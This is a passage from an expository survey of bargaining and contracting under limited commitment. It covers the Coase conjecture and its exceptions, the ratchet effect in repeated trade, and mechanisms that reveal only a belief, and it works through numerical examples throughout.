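The factor 1 − δ cancels, so the second plan is better when μ is above 1/3, whatever δ is. Even as δ rises, the seller reaches this last stage with a substantial group of high types still to serve. The same is true at each earlier stage, and only finitely many such groups fit into the market.

Suppose the buyer has the high value with probability 0.9. With full commitment, the seller would charge 3 and earn 2.7. Without it, and with δ at 0.99, she makes at most six offers, the last at a price of 1. The high type loses little by waiting for that price, so the seller has to open at about 1.10.

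Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*, and Gul and colleagues proved the general results. They start with the gap case, where the lowest buyer value is strictly above the seller's cost. Fudenberg et al. assumed a smooth demand curve whose slope is neither too flat nor too steep. Gul and colleagues needed only a limit on how fast values rise from the lowest one. This limit ensures that once few enough buyers remain, their values are so similar that the seller prefers to serve them all at once, so backward induction can start there.

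Under these conditions, an equilibrium exists, and every equilibrium outcome is also the outcome of a stationary equilibrium. The outcome is unique except in borderline cases where the seller is exactly indifferent between two opening prices. Trade ends after finitely many offers. As the time between offers shrinks to zero, the opening price falls to the buyer's lowest possible value and the time until the last sale goes to zero. This result, the Coase conjecture for the gap case, holds for every perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the sale to a single buyer, so it does not require a restriction to stationary strategies.

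Ausubel and colleagues point out that this model is awkward to use for explaining strikes or long negotiations, because real delays can arise in it only if something prevents the parties from making offers often, or if one party is much more patient than the other.

### When the lowest value equals the cost

Coase predicted that the price would fall to the seller's cost. In the gap case, it falls only to the lowest buyer value, which may be well above cost. The seller in the running example still earns 1 on a good that costs her nothing, but she can no longer charge the high type more than the low type.

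In the no-gap case, some buyers value the good at barely more than it costs the seller. Gul and colleagues consider this the more relevant case. A seller who cannot commit will eventually sell to every buyer who values the good above its cost, and in most markets some buyers value it only slightly above cost. With no gap, there is no belief at which she is ready to finish the sale with one last price. A stationary equilibrium still exists, but there can be others, including some that let her keep most of her monopoly profit.

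The standard example has a cost of zero and values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With full commitment, the seller charges ½ and earns 0.25. Without it, Gul and colleagues describe a stationary equilibrium, first derived by Stokey, in which the seller serves the same fraction of the remaining buyers each period. Solving the two equations gives an opening price of

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\delta}}{1+\sqrt{1-\delta}},$$

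and a profit of half that amount. At δ = 0.99, the opening price is about 0.09 and the profit about 0.045. Both approach zero as δ approaches 1, though slowly. To halve the opening price, one has to shorten the periods to roughly a quarter of their length.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, solved the same example numerically for finite horizons of 2 to 200 periods and several values of δ. With 200 periods and δ = 0.99, the seller sets an opening price of 0.115 and earns 0.058, or 23 per cent of the 0.25 she would earn with commitment.

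| Periods | Share of the commitment profit, δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 10 | 83% | 62% | 92% |
| 50 | 83% | 48% | 63% |
| 200 | 83% | 48% | 23% |

With only a few periods, a patient seller does well because the deadline is close. With 200 periods, the seller does best if δ is low, because impatient buyers will pay a high price to avoid waiting. The conjecture therefore requires both a long horizon and short periods, and a seller who can change her price only occasionally may keep much of her profit.

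The size of the gap also matters. Dilmé shows that if the buyer has only two possible values and δ is fixed, the seller's revenue approaches the full-commitment level as the low value approaches her cost. If the low value in the running example is 0.03 instead of 1, the seller gains so little from serving the low type that she is in no hurry to lower the price to his value. At δ = 0.99, she opens at about 0.64 and takes 23 cuts to bring the price down to 0.03. She doesn't have this protection when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because there is always another group of buyers just below the current price who are worth serving.

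### Several buyers and one good

A seller with one good and several potential buyers can hold an auction. With full commitment, she would usually set a reserve price, below which she keeps the good. But if no bid reaches it, she will want to hold another auction with a lower reserve. *Coasian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions* (Liu, Mierendorff and Shi, 2023) studies a seller who can commit to the rules and reserve price of the current auction but not to those of later ones.

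They prove that, as the time between auctions shrinks, the seller's profit in every symmetric stationary equilibrium approaches what she would earn from a single auction without a reserve price. Their result covers the no-gap case, and they credit McAfee and Vincent (1997) with the corresponding result for the gap case. The first reserve price doesn't have to fall to zero, but all later ones do, and they follow so quickly that the first hardly affects her profit.

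The seller keeps more of her profit here than with a single buyer, because the bidders compete. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she earns 0.417 with the best reserve price and 0.333 without a reserve, a loss of about a fifth. With a single buyer, she would lose all her profit.

### A buyer who can leave

In the models so far, a buyer who refuses every offer gets nothing, so he may as well stay and wait for a lower price. Board and Pycia (2014), in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, let him leave in any period for an alternative, such as another seller. They find a unique equilibrium, in which the seller charges the monopoly price in every period. According to Fanning (2022), this result requires only that the outside option be worth something to every buyer.

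To see why, suppose that both types in the running example can leave at the end of any period and get 0.2 elsewhere. The low type will then pay at most 0.8, and the high type at most 2.8. The seller never charges less than 0.8, by the same argument that kept the price at 1 or above earlier. So if the low type stays for another period, he gets at most 0.2, one period later. He would rather take the 0.2 now, so he leaves as soon as he has refused an offer.

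If the buyer is still there next period, he must be the high type, and the seller will charge him 2.8. That also leaves him only 0.2, so he gains nothing by waiting either. She can therefore open at 2.8, sell with probability one half and earn 1.4 instead of about 1. In the original model, she cuts her price because the buyers who remain after a refusal have lower values, but here those buyers have left.

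The argument works for any positive outside option, however small, provided each side expects the other to reason this way. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (May 2026) changes this last assumption by allowing each side to be a stubborn type who insists on a fixed price. If there are enough different kinds of buyers and stubborn types, then as stubborn types become very rare, the seller chooses a price below the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest buyer value, and the buyer immediately accepts or leaves. With a lowest value of 1 and a lowest outside option of 0.2, the price would be below 0.5, compared with the 2.8 that the seller could charge in the model without stubborn types.

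Half the lowest value is also roughly what a seller would get if she and a buyer known to have that value took turns making offers. Ausubel and colleagues report a related result for the version of the original game with alternating offers and no outside options. In the equilibrium that Ausubel and Deneckere consider most plausible, the buyer makes offers he knows the seller will refuse until she is convinced that he has the low value. He then offers δ/(1 + δ) times that value, and she accepts. Letting the buyer make offers thus lowers the final price but lengthens the negotiations.

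Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) discusses an empirical test that rejects the conjecture. One co-author of the test favours sellers' ability to commit as the explanation, while the other favours outside options.

### A seller who cannot serve everyone at once

If the seller faces many buyers instead of one, the Coase conjecture implies that she sells to the whole market almost instantly. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, point out that she would need an enormous capacity to produce or sell, which she would use only for a moment. Even the owner of all the land in Coase's example would need to hire and train many sales agents.

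In their model, the seller can buy more capacity at the start of any period, and it lasts forever. Each unit of capacity has a positive cost, which can be arbitrarily small. They hold this cost fixed and let both the time between sales and the gap between the lowest value and the seller's cost shrink towards zero. The seller then earns as much as if she could fix her capacity permanently at the start, which is at least 29.8 per cent of the static monopoly profit. If capacity were free, she would earn almost nothing.

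The seller can credibly keep her capacity low because the capacity she wants shrinks as the market does. At the start, she chooses the capacity that suits the whole market. After some sales, fewer buyers remain, and she would choose less capacity for them if she were starting afresh, so she is never tempted to buy more. Buyers can see that she will take a long time to reach those with the lowest values, so those with high values pay more to be served early.

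For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the seller earns about 0.14 with the best fixed capacity, or 56 per cent of the commitment profit of 0.25. She loses the rest because she cannot stop herself from eventually selling to everyone, and because her revenue arrives slowly.

A seller with one unit and one buyer does not have this protection, because she needs no extra capacity to serve him immediately. The cost must also depend on how fast she sells, since an ordinary cost per unit would only reduce what each sale is worth to her. McAfee and Wiseman contrast their result with an earlier model by Kahn, in which selling faster costs more but the seller cannot choose her capacity. In Kahn's model, profit vanishes as the cost of speed goes to zero.

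### A seller more patient than the buyer

Suppose the seller's discount factor is 0.99 and the buyer's is still 0.9. Waiting one period to sell to the low type at 1 now costs the seller only 0.01, while the high type will still pay 0.2 extra to avoid the wait. She therefore keeps charging more than 1 until the probability she assigns to the high type falls below 1/21, instead of 1/3. If that probability starts at ½, Dilmé's equations give an opening price of about 2.14, which falls to 1 after eight cuts. She earns about 1.39, compared with 1.05 when both discount factors are 0.9.

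She would still benefit from commitment. Dilmé shows that a committed seller who is more patient than the buyer no longer keeps the price constant, but sells to the high type at once and to the low type much later. With these numbers, she would earn about 1.83 by making the low type wait 32 periods. Without commitment she earns about 0.44 less, which is almost exactly the loss for a seller who is no more patient than the buyer.

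If the seller becomes ever more patient while the buyer's discount factor stays fixed, her revenue approaches the entire surplus, which is 2 in the running example. But extra patience doesn't protect her if she can change her price very often. Dilmé proves that for any fixed ratio between the two discount rates, the opening price still falls to the low value as the periods become shorter. If the seller's rate is a tenth of the buyer's, for instance, she makes about fourteen price cuts instead of one, but fourteen very short periods still pass quickly. The Coase conjecture therefore holds even when the buyer and seller aren't equally patient, provided the periods are so short that neither discounts much from one to the next.

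### Many goods and one buyer

Whitmeyer considers a seller with *K* different goods and a buyer whose value for each good is independently high or low. In each period, the seller can offer any bundles of her unsold goods. If each good is worth 3 or 1 with equal probability, the buyer's average value per good is close to 2 when *K* is large. A seller who could commit would offer all the goods together for slightly less than 2 each, and the buyer would almost certainly accept.

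Without commitment, her revenue depends on how *K* compares with the players' patience. Whitmeyer proves two limits, which hold in every equilibrium as *K* grows:

- If *K*(1 − δ) grows without bound, revenue per good approaches the average value, 2.
- If (1 − δ)*e*<sup>*AK*</sup> shrinks to zero, where *A* is a constant that depends on the values and their odds, revenue per good approaches the low value, 1.

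Suppose that δ is 0.99 and that the seller tries to sell 100 goods in separate negotiations. In each, she would charge 1.02 and then 1, and earn 1.005 on average. Now let her offer all 100 goods together, and return to separate negotiations in the next period if the buyer refuses. He would pay about 1.04 to get a good now instead of waiting if he values it at 3, and exactly 1 if he values it at 1. His average across the 100 goods will usually be close to 1.02. She can therefore charge 1.015 per good, and he will accept about 99% of the time. This earns her more than selling separately, so separate negotiations cannot be an equilibrium.

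The same reasoning rules out other equilibria with low revenue. If the buyer expects to pay *R* per good next period, he is willing to pay on average *R* + (1 − δ)(2 − *R*) per good today, which is more than *R* as long as *R* is below 2. When there are many goods, the seller can predict his total value well enough to charge him nearly that much. But the extra amount is proportional to 1 − δ, so when δ is too close to 1, the extra amount doesn't make up for the risk that he refuses. The first limit therefore requires *K* to grow faster than 1/(1 − δ).

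In the second limit, a buyer who values everything at 3 loses so little by waiting that he can pretend to value everything at 1. The condition is demanding, because 1 − δ must shrink exponentially as the number of goods grows. If it shrinks only in proportion to 1/*K*, neither condition holds, and the theorem doesn't determine the seller's revenue. The order of the limits also matters. For any fixed δ, revenue per good approaches 2 as the number of goods grows, but for any fixed number of goods, it falls back towards 1 as δ approaches 1.

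Whitmeyer's seller does well because the buyer's high and low values average out across the goods in the bundle. If his values were instead all high or all low, say because he is either rich or poor, the bundle would be worth 3 or 1 per good with equal probability, however many goods it contained. Bundling would then leave the seller with the same problem she had with one good.

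## Trading repeatedly with an agent who has a private type: the ratchet effect

Once a buyer has bought a durable good, the seller has no further use for what she has learnt about him. If he instead returns every period, for instance to rent a machine, she can use that knowledge each time. This gives an agent a reason to hide that he values the good highly or is productive, which economists call the ratchet effect. Laffont and Tirole give the examples of electric utilities, which often lose the benefit of their cost savings at the next review, and petrol-station tenants, whose rents rise when they do well.

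### Renting to the buyer worth 3 or 1

Suppose the seller rents out the good for two periods, and δ is 0.9. The buyer values each period's use at 3 or at 1, with equal probability, and his value never changes. With full commitment, the seller charges 3 in both periods and earns ½ × 3 × 1.9 = 2.85.

Without commitment, she will charge 3 in the second period if she knows he is the high type, and 1 if she knows he is the low type. Suppose that only the high type accepts her first price *p*. By accepting he gets 3 − *p* now and nothing later. By refusing he gets nothing now, but he passes for the low type and gains 2 next period, which is worth 1.8 today. He therefore accepts only if *p* is at most 1.2. At that price, the seller earns

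$$\tfrac12(1.2+0.9\times 3)+\tfrac12(0.9\times 1)=2.40.$$

She could also avoid learning anything at first by opening at 1, which both types accept. She then charges 3 and earns 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35 in total. Opening at 3 earns only 2.10 here, although it was her best plan when she had two chances to sell a durable good. A high type who rents at 1.2 returns and pays 3, whereas one who bought the durable good at 1.2 did not return.

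The seller therefore opens at 1.2 and loses 0.45, or 16 per cent of her commitment profit, compared with 5 per cent in the two-period sale.

### Taking the money and running

With more periods, the high type has more to gain from passing for the low type. The total discount weight on later periods, *W*, is 0.9 if one period remains after the current one, 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 if two remain, and δ/(1 − δ) = 9 if there is no last period. If a single refusal convinces the seller that the buyer is the low type, the high type gains 2*W* by refusing, so he will pay at most 3 − 2*W* to reveal himself.

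The low type must refuse this price, since otherwise acceptance would not identify the high type. But when *W* is above 1, the price 3 − 2*W* is below 1, so the low type would accept it and then refuse the price of 3 in every later period. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, call this the "take the money and run" strategy.

With a high value *h* and a low value ℓ, the separating price *h* − (*h* − ℓ)*W* is at least ℓ exactly when *W* ≤ 1. Full separation therefore requires *W* ≤ 1, whatever the two values are. If there is no last period, δ can be at most ½.

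Working backward shows what a patient seller does instead. With three periods and δ = 0.9, she charges 1 in the first period, learns nothing, and then follows the two-period plan, which earns her 1 + 0.9 × 2.40 = 3.16. Opening at 1.38 would achieve partial separation, since the high type would accept with probability one half, but it would earn her only 2.91. With four or more periods to go, even partial separation is impossible, because a high type who accepts a price that the low type refuses gains at most 2, while refusing is worth more than 3 to him. So she charges 1 until two periods remain.

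| Periods | Seller, full commitment | Seller, spot contracts | Buyer, spot contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 3.16 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 9.77 | 6.73 | 6.08 |
| no last period | 15 | 10 | 10 |

In the last row's equilibrium, the seller charges 1 forever. The high type refuses any higher price, because by accepting it he would lose a gain of 2 in every later period. Both types rent in every period, so no surplus is lost. With full commitment, the low type would never rent, and a surplus of 5 would be lost.

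Hart and Tirole studied the case of two types and a finite horizon, and Schmidt extended it in 1993 to any finite number of types. Devanur and colleagues summarise the results as follows: in every PBE, the seller sets the price at the buyer's lowest possible value until the last few periods, whose number does not grow with the horizon. If the buyer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and nobody discounts, the seller's total revenue over *n* periods therefore stays below a fixed bound, while a seller with full commitment earns *n*/4.

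In this example, the seller earns slightly less from renting than from selling. A machine that lasts forever and is worth 3 or 1 per period is worth 30 or 10 in total. By the durable-good calculation, she could sell it for 12 at first and then for 10, and earn 10.5, compared with 10 from renting. According to lecture notes on Hart and Tirole, this loss disappears if the seller cannot recognise returning customers. What a customer does today then has no effect on what she charges him tomorrow, so she charges 3 every time and earns 15.

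A seller who recognises her customers can recover a little by promising never to raise the price after a purchase, though she may still lower it. Phone and internet companies make such promises in annual contracts. In the example with no last period, she would first charge 1.2. The high type would accept and pay 1.2 forever, and if the buyer refused, the seller would charge 1. This earns her 10.5, the same as selling the machine. Devanur and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds generally when there is no last period and values are continuously distributed. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *n* undiscounted periods, they find that the promise raises her revenue to about √(*n*/2). Over 100 periods she earns about 7, compared with 25 under full commitment. The next section discusses renegotiable long-term rental contracts, which protect the buyer in a similar way.

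### A regulated firm with many possible types

In the rental example, the seller can still separate the types if the future matters little enough. In Laffont and Tirole's model of regulation, full separation is impossible however little the future matters, because there is a continuum of types.

A firm carries out a project in each of two periods at a cost of *c* = β − *e*. The firm's inefficiency β is fixed and known only to the firm, and *e* is its effort to reduce costs. Effort costs the firm ψ(*e*), which rises ever more steeply. The regulator sees *c*, reimburses it, and also pays the firm *s*, which depends on *c*. The firm's payoff is *s* − ψ(*e*), and it can quit at any time and get zero. If the regulator knew β, she would require the effort *e*\* at which another unit of effort costs as much as it saves, so that ψ′(*e*\*) = 1. She would pay only ψ(*e*\*), leaving the firm with a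 payoff of zero.

Suppose that the firm's first-period cost reveals β exactly, so that it earns nothing in the second period. It might gain by pretending to be slightly less efficient. If it produces at the cost meant for type β + *x*, with *x* small, the regulator sets a second-period cost target that the firm can meet with *x* less effort than *e*\*. It saves about *x*, which is worth δ*x* today. To see what this does to its first-period payoff, define

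$$D=s'(\beta)+\psi'(\beta-c(\beta))\,c'(\beta),$$

the rate at which that payoff changes as the firm moves towards the contract of a less efficient type. To deter the pretence, the regulator needs *D* + δ ≤ 0. A less efficient type's contract must therefore be worse for the firm in the first period, by at least δ for each unit of β.

But then the firm would rather pretend to be slightly more efficient. In the first period, it gains at least δ for each unit by which it exaggerates. In the second, the regulator asks for more than the firm can profitably deliver, so the firm quits and earns zero, the same as if it had been truthful. Deterring this pretence requires *D* ≥ 0, which contradicts the first condition. So no first-period payment scheme can separate all the types, even when full separation would be feasible and optimal in a single period.

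The argument depends on the firm's option to quit, because a firm that had to stay would be worse off for having exaggerated. Laffont and Tirole cite a result by Baron and Besanko that separation becomes feasible again if the firm commits to staying and the regulator has to treat it fairly.

In a one-period problem, the principal usually needs to stop only efficient types from imitating inefficient ones. Here, the reward that stops them tempts inefficient types to imitate efficient ones, so the incentive constraints can bind in both directions. The rental example has the same structure, since the high type's constraint keeps the separating price at or below 3 − 2*W* and the low type's keeps it at or above 1. Laffont and Tirole report that, with two types of firm, there can be equilibria in which both types randomise between the same two cost levels. The number of possible patterns grows quickly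 with the number of types, so the best scheme becomes hard to find even numerically.

The regulator may still be able to separate groups of types. If ψ(*e*) = α*e*²/2 and each group occupies an interval of β and produces at a single cost, the costs of any two groups must differ by at least δ/α. The efficient effort *e*\* is 1/α, so with δ = 0.9 the gap is at least 90 per cent of the efficient effort. If the regulator is already fairly sure of β, the efficient costs of all the types lie close together, so costs that far apart would require some firms to work much too hard or much too little.

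Laffont and Tirole prove that, when the range of β is small enough, the regulator can improve on a single cost target only if almost all types still produce at the same cost, or if the equilibrium is extremely complicated, with types alternating infinitely often between cost levels. With a single target, the most efficient firms can get by with little effort, while the least efficient work harder than they would if the regulator knew their type.

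### A worker whom the firm can let go

Laffont and Tirole's game has only two periods. In Gerardi and Maestri's model, a firm and a worker may stay together forever, and pooling is wasteful. In each period, the worker can produce a good of any quality *q* between 0 and 1, at a cost of θ*q*. He knows whether θ is low (θ<sub>L</sub>) or high (θ<sub>H</sub>). He also gives up an outside income of α in every period he stays. Each period, the firm offers a menu of contracts, each specifying a quality and a wage for that period only. If the worker rejects them all, the relationship ends.

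Suppose the firm wants to learn the worker's type and keep him either way. It offers quality *q*<sub>L</sub> at wage *x*<sub>L</sub> to the low-cost worker and *q*<sub>H</sub> at *x*<sub>H</sub> to the high-cost worker. Once it knows his type, it asks for the efficient quality and pays just enough to keep him. The efficient quality for the high-cost worker is *q*\*<sub>H</sub>. By imitating him, the low-cost worker can therefore earn (θ<sub>H</sub> − θ<sub>L</sub>)*q*\*<sub>H</sub> in every later period. The two types choose the intended contracts only if

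$$x_L-\theta_L q_L\;\ge\;x_H-\theta_L q_H+W(\theta_H-\theta_L)q_H^*,$$
$$x_H-\theta_H q_H\;\ge\;x_L-\theta_H q_L.$$

The second condition stops the high-cost worker from taking the generous contract and then quitting. Adding the two conditions cancels the wages and leaves

$$q_L-q_H\;\ge\;W q_H^*.$$

Today's difference in quality must therefore be at least *W* times the quality that the high-cost worker will produce later. In the rental example, the corresponding quantities are both 1, so the condition is *W* ≤ 1. In the worker's case, today's difference in quality is at most 1, so separation without dismissal is impossible if δ is above 1/(1 + *q*\*<sub>H</sub>).

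If the players are much less patient, the firm can learn the type in a limited number of periods. Gerardi and Maestri construct an equilibrium in which this happens for almost every δ below 1 − *q*\*<sub>H</sub>/*q*\*<sub>L</sub>, where *q*\*<sub>L</sub> is the efficient quality for the low-cost worker. If the firm thinks a low-cost worker is unlikely, it offers two contracts each period. The high-cost worker always takes the first, and the low-cost worker randomises until he reveals his type.

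A patient firm has two simple options. It can pool the types forever by offering the best contract that the high-cost worker will accept, or it can pay only what the low-cost worker needs, in which case the high-cost worker leaves at once. For example, let quality *q* be worth 3*q* − *q*² to the firm, let θ be 1 or 2, and let α be 1/16. The efficient quality is then 1 for the low-cost worker and ½ for the high-cost worker, and separation without dismissal fails once δ exceeds 2/3. Pooling earns the firm 3/16 per period. Paying only what the low-cost worker needs earns it 15/16 per period if the worker has a low cost, and nothing otherwise. The firm is indifferent between the two options when the probability of a low cost is 1/5.

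Gerardi and Maestri prove that, as δ approaches 1, every PBE approaches one of two outcomes. If the initial probability of a low cost is below 1/5, the dividing line in this example, the firm pools the types and never learns the worker's cost. If it is above 1/5, the high-cost worker leaves almost immediately. The proof doesn't restrict the players to stationary strategies.

The argument starts from beliefs so optimistic that a firm with full commitment would also dismiss the high-cost worker. Now suppose that, at a slightly lower belief, some contract would make the firm optimistic enough to dismiss him. A low-cost worker who accepts this contract will earn almost nothing afterwards, so if he could otherwise earn a lot by imitating the high-cost worker, the firm must pay him more today. But then the high-cost worker would accept the contract too, collect the payment and quit. The firm therefore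 cannot use such a contract and also keep the high-cost worker for long. Repeating this step extends the result to every belief above the dividing line.

With full commitment, the firm would dismiss the high-cost worker only if the probability of a low cost exceeded 1/3. At a probability of 1/4, it would keep both types, ask the high-cost worker for quality 1/3, and earn 0.271 per period on average. Without commitment, the firm dismisses the high-cost worker and earns 0.234. The low-cost worker would have earned 1/3 per period above his costs with commitment, but now only covers them. Neither side gains from the lack of commitment, unlike in the rental example, where the agent did, and their combined surplus falls.

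The result depends on the rule that refusing every contract ends the relationship. If the worker can refuse and still receive an offer in the next period, he can resist low wages even after the firm learns his type. Gerardi and Maestri show that a patient firm can then earn almost as much as it would with full commitment. These equilibria rely on punishing past behavior, which a later section examines.

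### Learning in bad times

The ratchet effect is weaker if the principal will rarely want to deal with the less attractive type. In *Progressive Learning*, Acharya and Ortner (2017) study an employer whose benefit from the agent's work changes over time. Both the employer and the agent observe this benefit, but only the agent knows the cost of working, which never changes.

The rental example works the same way if the seller's cost changes. Suppose serving the buyer costs her nothing in good times and 2 in bad times, so that only the high type is worth serving in bad times. Let *W*<sub>g</sub> be the expected discount weight on later good periods. A high type who passes for the low type will rent at 1 in good times and not at all in bad times, so he expects to gain 2*W*<sub>g</sub>. The seller can therefore separate the types in a bad period at a price of 3 − 2*W*<sub>g</sub>, provided *W*<sub>g</sub>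 is at most 1.

Suppose δ is 0.9, good periods turn bad with probability 1/10, and bad periods turn good with probability 1/50. In good times, *W*<sub>g</sub> is 4.67, so the seller charges 1 and learns nothing. In bad times, the corresponding value is 0.87. In the first bad period, she asks 1.27 and only the high type accepts. She loses 0.73 on that sale, but from then on she can charge him 3. The high type gains as much as he would have by hiding his value, so the seller keeps the whole benefit of serving him in bad times.

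If bad times also end with probability 1/10, *W*<sub>g</sub> is 3.2 even in a bad period, and separation is impossible. The high type goes without the good in every bad period, although it is worth 3 to him and costs 2 to provide. In Hart and Tirole's rental model, patient players waste almost no surplus, but when conditions change, the same reluctance to reveal information can waste surplus permanently.

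Acharya and Ortner show that if worse current conditions also mean worse prospects, the principal learns about the agent's type only in bad times. With many types, she may learn in several steps. Under some conditions, she eventually learns enough to earn as much as if she had known the agent's type from the start.

Early luck can also have lasting effects. Suppose good times eventually become permanent. A seller who goes through a bad period before then may learn the buyer's type, while a seller who does not will never learn it. Applied to employment, the model implies that output rises and pay falls after a bad spell. Acharya and Ortner cite evidence that recessions are followed by higher productivity and have lasting effects on wages, but this evidence does not separate the ratchet effect from other explanations.

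They also list remedies that other economists have proposed. Competition from other employers for experienced workers can protect a worker who reveals that he is productive, and a principal can delegate contracting to an independent third party.

### When the buyer's value changes

The ratchet effect might also weaken if the agent's own type changes, since what he reveals today will matter less tomorrow. In *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, Banchio and Yang (2021) study a seller who offers a buyer a new unit in each of two periods. The buyer's value changes between periods, and a higher value today makes a higher value tomorrow more likely but not certain.

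With full commitment, the seller would base her second price on the buyer's first decision, promising a lower price after a purchase than after a refusal, like a loyalty discount. She can charge him for the discount in advance because he has not yet privately learned exactly what the second unit will be worth to him.

Without commitment, she instead raises the price after a purchase, because the purchase suggests that his value is high and likely to stay high. She would prefer the second price to be lower after a purchase, so the closest she could come to her preferred plan would be to charge the same second price whether or not he bought. Banchio and Yang prove that her equilibrium revenue is never higher than if she had posted both prices in advance, however weakly the two values are related. If the distribution of values is the same in both periods, she can do no better than charge the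 ordinary monopoly price in both.

The theorem requires some regularity in how values are distributed. It also requires the seller to attribute an unexpected response to the type with the most to gain from it. The seller can still learn about the buyer under these conditions, but Banchio and Yang show that what she learns does not earn her more than fixed prices would. Kennan found in 2001, in a related model with two possible values, that a seller does learn when the buyer's value can change. Adjusting prices can raise the seller's profit without commitment if a high value today makes a low value tomorrow more likely, or if the two goods are substitutes, because the ratchet effect then need not arise.

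### Buyers who do not look ahead

Everyone in these models anticipates how the seller will use what she learns. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, instead assume that some buyers are naive and accept any price up to their value without considering later prices. The seller cannot tell naive buyers from sophisticated ones.

In their two-period model, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and nobody discounts. If every buyer is naive, the seller opens at 4/7, keeps that price after a purchase and halves it after a refusal. She earns 0.571, compared with 0.5 if she charges the monopoly price of ½ twice. If every buyer is sophisticated, she opens at 0.3 and only buyers with values above 0.6 accept. She then charges 0.6 after a purchase and 0.3 after a refusal, and earns 0.45.

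The seller's revenue falls at first as the share of naive buyers grows from zero, reaching a minimum of about 0.436 when 63 per cent of buyers are sophisticated. At that point she switches to a high opening price aimed at the naive buyers, and her revenue begins to rise with their share.

Naive buyers always bring in more revenue per head than sophisticated ones, so the initial fall in revenue must come from the prices. A naive buyer refuses a low opening price only if his value is low, so once there are some naive buyers, the seller sometimes responds to a refusal with an even lower price. This makes refusing more attractive to sophisticated buyers, and the seller has to lower her opening price to get them to buy. With full commitment, this does not happen, and more naive buyers always mean more revenue.

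Over a long horizon, even a few naive buyers can make a large difference. Suppose values are spread over an interval that starts at zero, there is no last period, and δ is at least ½. If all buyers are sophisticated, the game has an equilibrium like the one in the last row of the rental table, in which the seller charges the lowest value, here zero, forever. If any buyers are naive, this can't be an equilibrium, because the seller could earn something by charging a positive price and selling only to them.

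Patel and colleagues then construct an equilibrium in which the seller does learn about the buyer's value. Values are 1, 10 or 20 with equal probability, δ is 2/3, and a tiny share of buyers are naive. The seller opens at a price of 2, and among the sophisticated buyers only those with a value of 20 accept. She then charges 10 forever after an acceptance and 1 forever after a refusal. A buyer with a value of 20 gets 18 + 2 × 10 = 38 if he accepts and 2 × 19 = 38 if he refuses, so he is willing to accept. The seller earns 8.67, compared with 3 if she charged 1 forever and 20 with full commitment.

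In this example *W* is 2, yet the seller separates the highest type. The condition *W* ≤ 1 rests on the assumption that a buyer who reveals himself will pay his full value from then on, but here the price never rises above 10. If the seller asked 15, a sophisticated buyer would refuse, because accepting would lead her to charge him 20 forever. He would gain 5 by accepting, and 20 by refusing and paying 10 from the next period on. Only naive buyers would pay 15, and there are too few of them to make that price worthwhile.

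The same behaviour is still an equilibrium if there are no naive buyers. The seller then knows that a buyer who accepted 2 has a value of 20, but she continues to charge him 10 because he would refuse any higher price. Her strategy is Markov, so restricting attention to Markov strategies does not exclude this equilibrium. Immorlica and three co-authors argued in 2017 for the equilibrium without learning, partly by ruling out prices below the buyer's lowest possible value. Acharya and Ortner require that the principal take as much as she can from an agent whose type she knows, which would also exclude a permanent price of 10. Patel and colleagues reply that a seller who suspects that her buyer might be naive has a reason to charge such a price, and that a prediction that fails when there are a few naive buyers is not a good one to select.

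They also prove a more general lower bound on the seller's revenue. It applies to equilibria in which buyers with higher values are more willing to buy, the seller's prices stay within the range of values that naive buyers might still have, and she always expects to earn at least the lowest of those values in every later period. If values are continuously distributed and satisfy a standard regularity condition, she earns at least a fraction δ(1 − δ) of what she would earn from the sophisticated buyers with full commitment. This fraction does not depend on how many buyers are naive. It is 22 per cent when δ is 2/3 and 9 per cent when δ is 0.9, and falls to zero as the players become more patient.

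## Richer and longer contracts: one-period mechanisms and renegotiation

In most of the models so far, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. A seller who can bind herself for one period could instead offer a lottery, a menu, or a more elaborate procedure that takes the buyer's answer and shows the seller only part of it. She could also sign a contract for many periods, knowing that she and the buyer may change it later. Economists call the rules of any such contract a mechanism.

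### Why the ordinary revelation principle fails

By the revelation principle, a principal with full commitment can do no better than the best mechanism in which the agent reports his type truthfully. If each type of agent follows his best plan under a given mechanism, however complicated, the principal could instead ask the agent for his type and promise to carry out that type's plan for him. The agent has no reason to lie, because a lie only gets him the result of another type's plan, which he could have followed under the original mechanism.

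Doval and Skreta explain that this fails under limited commitment because a truthful report reveals the agent's type to the principal, who cannot commit to ignoring it in the next period.

The running example with two chances to sell and δ = 0.9 shows the problem. In equilibrium, the seller charges 3 in both periods, the high type buys at once with probability one half, and the seller earns 1.425. Suppose she tries to get the same result by asking the buyer for his value. If he reports 3, he gets the good at a price of 3 with probability one half, and if he reports 1, he gets nothing yet. If both types told the truth, she would charge 1 in the second period after a report of 1, so the high type would lie and gain 1.8. To make him tell the truth, she would have to leave him a payoff of 1.8, and then she could earn at most 1.05.

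Bester and Strausz (2001) gave the first general analysis of this problem, for mechanisms in which the principal sees the agent's message. They showed that one message per type is still enough to reach any outcome that cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other, but the agent may have to lie some of the time. In the example, the high type reports 3 half the time and 1 half the time. After a report of 1, the seller believes the type is high with probability 1/3, so she is willing to charge 3 again.

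This repair is awkward to use because the theorist must work out both how often each type lies and what the principal infers from each message at the same time. The result also covers only finitely many types and doesn't extend to games without a last period.

### A mechanism that releases a belief

Doval and Skreta hide the report from the principal instead. Their mechanism works in four steps:

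1. The agent privately reports his type.
2. The mechanism draws a belief about his type, with odds that depend on the report.
3. It draws an allocation, such as a sale at a certain price, with odds that depend only on that belief.
4. The principal sees the belief and the allocation, but not the report.

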